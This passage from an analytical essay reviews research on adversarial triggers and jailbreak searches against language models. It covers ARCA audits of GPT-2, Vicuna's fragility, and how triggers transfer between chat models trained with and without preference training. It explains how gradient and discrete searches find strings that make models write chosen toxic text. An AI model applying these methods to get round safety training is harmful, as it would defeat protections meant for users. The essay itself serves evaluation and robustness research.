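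We can try to correct the Vicuna result in the same way. If ARCA finds 11.1% of the solutions that exist, its 8% success rate on Vicuna would mean that about 72% of the cases had a solution. But the test cases were probably much harder than the real task, because ARCA made GPT-2 write a chosen toxic phrase in up to 84% of attempts. If ARCA finds 84% of solutions, only about 10% of the Vicuna cases had one. The 8% success rate was therefore compatible with Vicuna being either fairly robust or very fragile. Zou and colleagues later showed that it was fragile, using a stronger search that broke it almost every time.

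Carlini and colleagues had another reason to suspect that Vicuna was fragile. They attacked four models that read images as well as text, one of which, MiniGPT-4, contains Vicuna with its parameters unchanged. Pixels are much easier to search over than tokens, and the attack made all four models produce the chosen toxic text every time. An image can put the language model into states that no text would, so this did not prove that a text string could have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that one could.

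GPT-2 was a good choice for the brute-force test because the researchers needed a model they could run millions of times with little compute. The target words were harmless and the test measured how well the attacks worked, so it didn't matter that GPT-2 had no safety behaviour. Carlini and colleagues argued that a search that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on a model that is harder to attack.

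### Searching as auditing

The people who developed ARCA had not set out to jailbreak anything. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find a model's unexpected behaviours before anyone deployed it, and called this auditing. An auditor writes down a score φ(x, o) that is high when a prompt x and an output o show the behaviour in question. The search then looks for a pair that maximises

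φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where the second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to write after x, and λ sets its weight. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output, until the model really does continue x with o when it always takes the most probable token.

In one test on GPT-2, Jones and colleagues collected short comments on news articles that at least half of the human annotators had judged toxic, including 592 that were three tokens long. They then searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make the model write those comments. ARCA's success rate on the three-token comments was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. These percentages leave out every comment that no run of any method elicited. Over all the comments, ARCA failed more often than it succeeded, and Carlini and colleagues put its raw rate on GPT-2 under 40%. The 58%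 is a fair way to compare the methods, but it does not measure the share of toxic comments that GPT-2 can be made to write. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by establishing, without using the attacks under test, that solutions existed.

Calling the search an audit avoids some of the trouble with the word "attack". An audit can reveal behaviour that nobody trained the model to avoid, and the auditor then decides whether it matters for the planned use. Some of what Jones and colleagues found was wrong by any standard. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas. It also named Rick Scott as the governor of Florida, an office he had previously held.

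The toxic results are harder to judge. In a second test the prompt had to be non-toxic, but the researchers scored each token separately, so a prompt could pass even if its words were hostile in combination. One prompt they feature calls a politician "disrespectful", and GPT-2 continues it with an insult, as a person might well have done.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't certify that a model lacks a particular failure. Like a failed attack, an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the failure is absent.

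They also tested whether prompts found on GPT-2 work on GPT-3, a much larger model. They gave it 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 write a toxic comment. GPT-3 wrote the same comment as GPT-2 after 4 of them and began with the same token after 50. The researchers judged 21 of GPT-3's outputs toxic. They don't report how often GPT-3 writes toxic text after other three-token prompts, so there is no base rate to compare the 21% with. Many of the prompts they print contain insults or words linked to crime, and any model that has learned how people write online would sometimes continue those with abuse. The result is some evidence that base models with similar training text share weaknesses. It isn't evidence about refusals, because the prompts contained no request that GPT-3 could refuse.

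### Do triggers transfer between models trained to refuse?

The 2019 trigger worked about as well on a larger GPT-2 as on the one it was made for. OpenAI had trained both on the same text, and neither had any safety training that could have differed. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether triggers transfer between chat models, using the search of Zou and colleagues on 13 open models. They measured the effect of a trigger as

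ΔASR = max(0, success rate with the trigger − success rate without it)

The success rate alone does not show whether an attack works, because some models give harmful answers without one. ΔASR, the increase in success rate over the rate without an attack, is also flawed, because its maximum is 27 percentage points for a model that already answers 73% of harmful requests. But reporting it would have kept readers from treating Falcon's 84% and Vicuna's 100% as the same kind of result.

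Triggers that Meade and colleagues optimised on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, worked on some other models but not others. The average ΔASR was close to zero for the six models given preference training such as RLHF or DPO (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). Triggers did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models. Optimising triggers directly on the target model often failed too. Three triggers made for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points.

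Models that had learned to refuse only from example answers were far easier to break. After 100 steps of the search, triggers for these models had a ΔASR of at least 40 points, while triggers for the smaller Llama 2 chat model and a Starling model were still at zero. Yet some of the easily broken models looked very safe in ordinary testing. One that Meade and colleagues trained on a Llama 2 chat model's replies gave fewer harmful answers than Starling, on average, across five sets of harmful requests. So a low base rate of harmful answers doesn't imply robustness, just as a high one, like Falcon's, doesn't imply that an attack worked.

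It is less clear that preference training caused the difference, because the two groups of models also differ in their developers, data and amount of testing. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once with DPO and once on example answers alone. The two versions were equally easy to break, but the researchers suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly.

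The near-zero results are also lower bounds. Meade and colleagues ran each search for up to 24 hours, and some searches never found a trigger that worked. Zou and colleagues had found a single string that worked on most requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, so effective strings exist for at least one model in the resistant group. Meade and colleagues say they have shown only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

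### What GPT-2 can be used to show

The GPT-2 experiments are good evidence for a few claims:

- A gradient search can find short strings that make a base model write a chosen kind of text far more often than it otherwise would.
- Such strings can also work on a larger base model trained on the same text.
- Testing an untuned model with ordinary prompts can badly underestimate its worst behaviour, which matters to anyone who builds a product on one.
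- A search method that misses known solutions on GPT-2 is too weak to certify any other model.

They are poor evidence for others:

- That refusal training is easy to defeat. GPT-2 had none, and the same search methods did much worse on Vicuna.
- That a trigger for one chat model will work on another.
- That newer base models are as easy to steer. ARCA did worse on LLaMA than on GPT-2.

Researchers still test untuned models, including GPT-2, and some now state that the models are unaligned. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use a large GPT-2 and the base versions of several recent models. They explain that these models "have not undergone safety alignment" and are therefore more likely to produce toxic language when provoked. Their method is close to the reverse of the 2019 search. It makes small random changes to a prompt's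 embeddings, scores the toxicity of the model's output, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. Because the aim is to make the output less toxic, the argument doesn't depend on the models having refused before. Meade and colleagues also distinguish the unaligned and aligned settings, crediting Wallace and colleagues with a way to find strings that elicit desired predictions and Zou and colleagues with adapting it to aligned models.

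Other recent papers use terms more loosely. Lin, Brown and colleagues say they study chat models but include the base version of Llama, and Maini and colleagues call a base rate an "attack success rate".
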